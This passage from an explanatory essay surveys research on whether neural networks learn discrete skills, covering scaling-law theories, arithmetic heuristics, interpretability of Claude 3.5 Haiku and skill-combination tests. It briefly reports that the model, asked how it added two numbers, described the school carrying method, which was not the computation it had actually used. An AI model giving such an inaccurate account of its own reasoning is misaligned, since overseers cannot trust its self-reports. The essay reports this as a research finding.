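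But the models fit the simple version for only a few words, whose predictions improved in one jump. Predictions of most words improved gradually across several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions use many quanta, just as many genes influence a person's height. They also say that their riskiest assumption was that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces, and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

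To look for real quanta, the researchers took 10,000 words and word fragments that the smallest model had predicted well. For each, they calculated how small changes to the network's parameters would affect the prediction. They then grouped predictions with similar results, assuming that these use the same parts of the network. Many of the groups made sense, including one of numbers that continued a sequence, taken from many different texts. The groups' sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The method also places each prediction in only one group, so it can't show how much of the network different groups share.

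Later work keeps the idea of separate skills but gives a different account of how networks learn them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the pattern of common and rare subtasks from more basic assumptions about data. It suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than fully learning one before starting the next. In this theory, the separate subtasks come from the structure of the data, and the learning method is general-purpose, as in Cannell's account of the brain.

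*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the theory's predictions with published results and finds that the original model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the learning of the next. This model seems to match published results better, though the paper does not claim that it fully describes them. If skills depend on one another in this way, they are less independent than the original theory assumed.

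The smooth curve is weak evidence for any of these theories because, like positive correlations between test scores, it can have quite different causes. Some mathematicians and physicists derive the same kind of curve from networks that approximate a smooth function more and more closely, with no separate skills. Researchers can tell which cause is at work only by looking inside the network.

### How networks do sums

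In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than the school method or a lookup table. One neuron might become active when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another when one of the numbers is even. Together, the neurons make the right answer more likely than the others, though none of them works it out alone.

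This is good evidence that what looks like one ability can consist of many narrow parts. Someone who sees a model add correctly would not guess that it has a neuron for answers between 150 and 180. But these narrow parts don't correspond to separate tasks, because each neuron helps with thousands of different sums and each sum uses many neurons.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model estimated the size of the answer along one path and worked out its last digit along another. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described the method of carrying taught in school.

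One of the features used for the last digit of a sum responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was active in texts with no plus sign. For example, it helped the model predict the year in a journal reference, apparently by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. So the model also used what it had learned about addition in text that doesn't look like arithmetic.

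The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, while separate features chose the language of the answer. A larger model shared a greater proportion of its features between languages than a smaller one. If this continues in still larger models, they will rely more on shared parts as they improve.

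Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the examples may be cases in which the model's computation happened to be easy to follow. The method also works on a simplified copy of the model. Both studies used models that are now old and fairly small, and newer models may do sums differently.

The number of parts can also depend on how researchers describe them. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. They found a series of features, each active over a different range of lengths, which could be described as many narrow counters. But as the line grows, the model's activity also moves along a single smooth curve, and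 each feature covers one stretch of it, so it is also accurate to say that the model has one counter.

### A thousand skills in sets of four

A mind with a modest number of parts could do an enormous number of tasks by combining them. Suppose that someone has 1,000 skills and that each task needs a different set of four. The number of possible tasks is:

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 41 billion

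Counting a separate ability for each task would overstate the number of abilities by a factor of about 41 million. A real mind can avoid the storage problem that rules out Block's conversation machine because it needs to store only the skills and a way to combine them.

In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Dingli Yu, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues tested whether language models can combine skills. They listed about a hundred skills, such as using a metaphor, making a statistical argument and showing a self-serving bias. They then randomly picked a few skills and an uncommon topic, such as duelling, and asked a model to write a short text on that topic using all the skills. A hundred skills make about 3.9 million sets of four and 75 million sets of five, even before counting topics, so the training data is unlikely to contain examples of most combinations. GPT-4 managed to combine five skills in a fair number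 of cases, while many weaker models struggled with three.

The test has limits. Language models did most of the marking, and a text can contain a metaphor and a biased remark that don't depend on each other. Solving a mathematics problem is more demanding because each step has to use the result of the one before. The list of skills also depends on a choice about what to count as one skill, and "making a statistical argument" may itself involve many smaller ones.

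Knowing the separate skills is also not enough, because a model may be able to write a metaphor and a statistical argument but fail to fit both into three sentences. If combining skills is itself a skill, all 41 billion tasks would use it, which would make it a good candidate for a general ability. Duncan proposes a similar role for the multiple-demand network, which he thinks divides a complex task into simpler steps and brings together what each step needs.

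Haoyu Zhao and colleagues tested this idea in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024). They trained fairly small models on texts that combined two or three skills, and the models became better at combining four or five. The models also became better at combining skills that the researchers had left out of the training texts. The models had apparently learned something about combining skills that applied beyond the ones they had practised.
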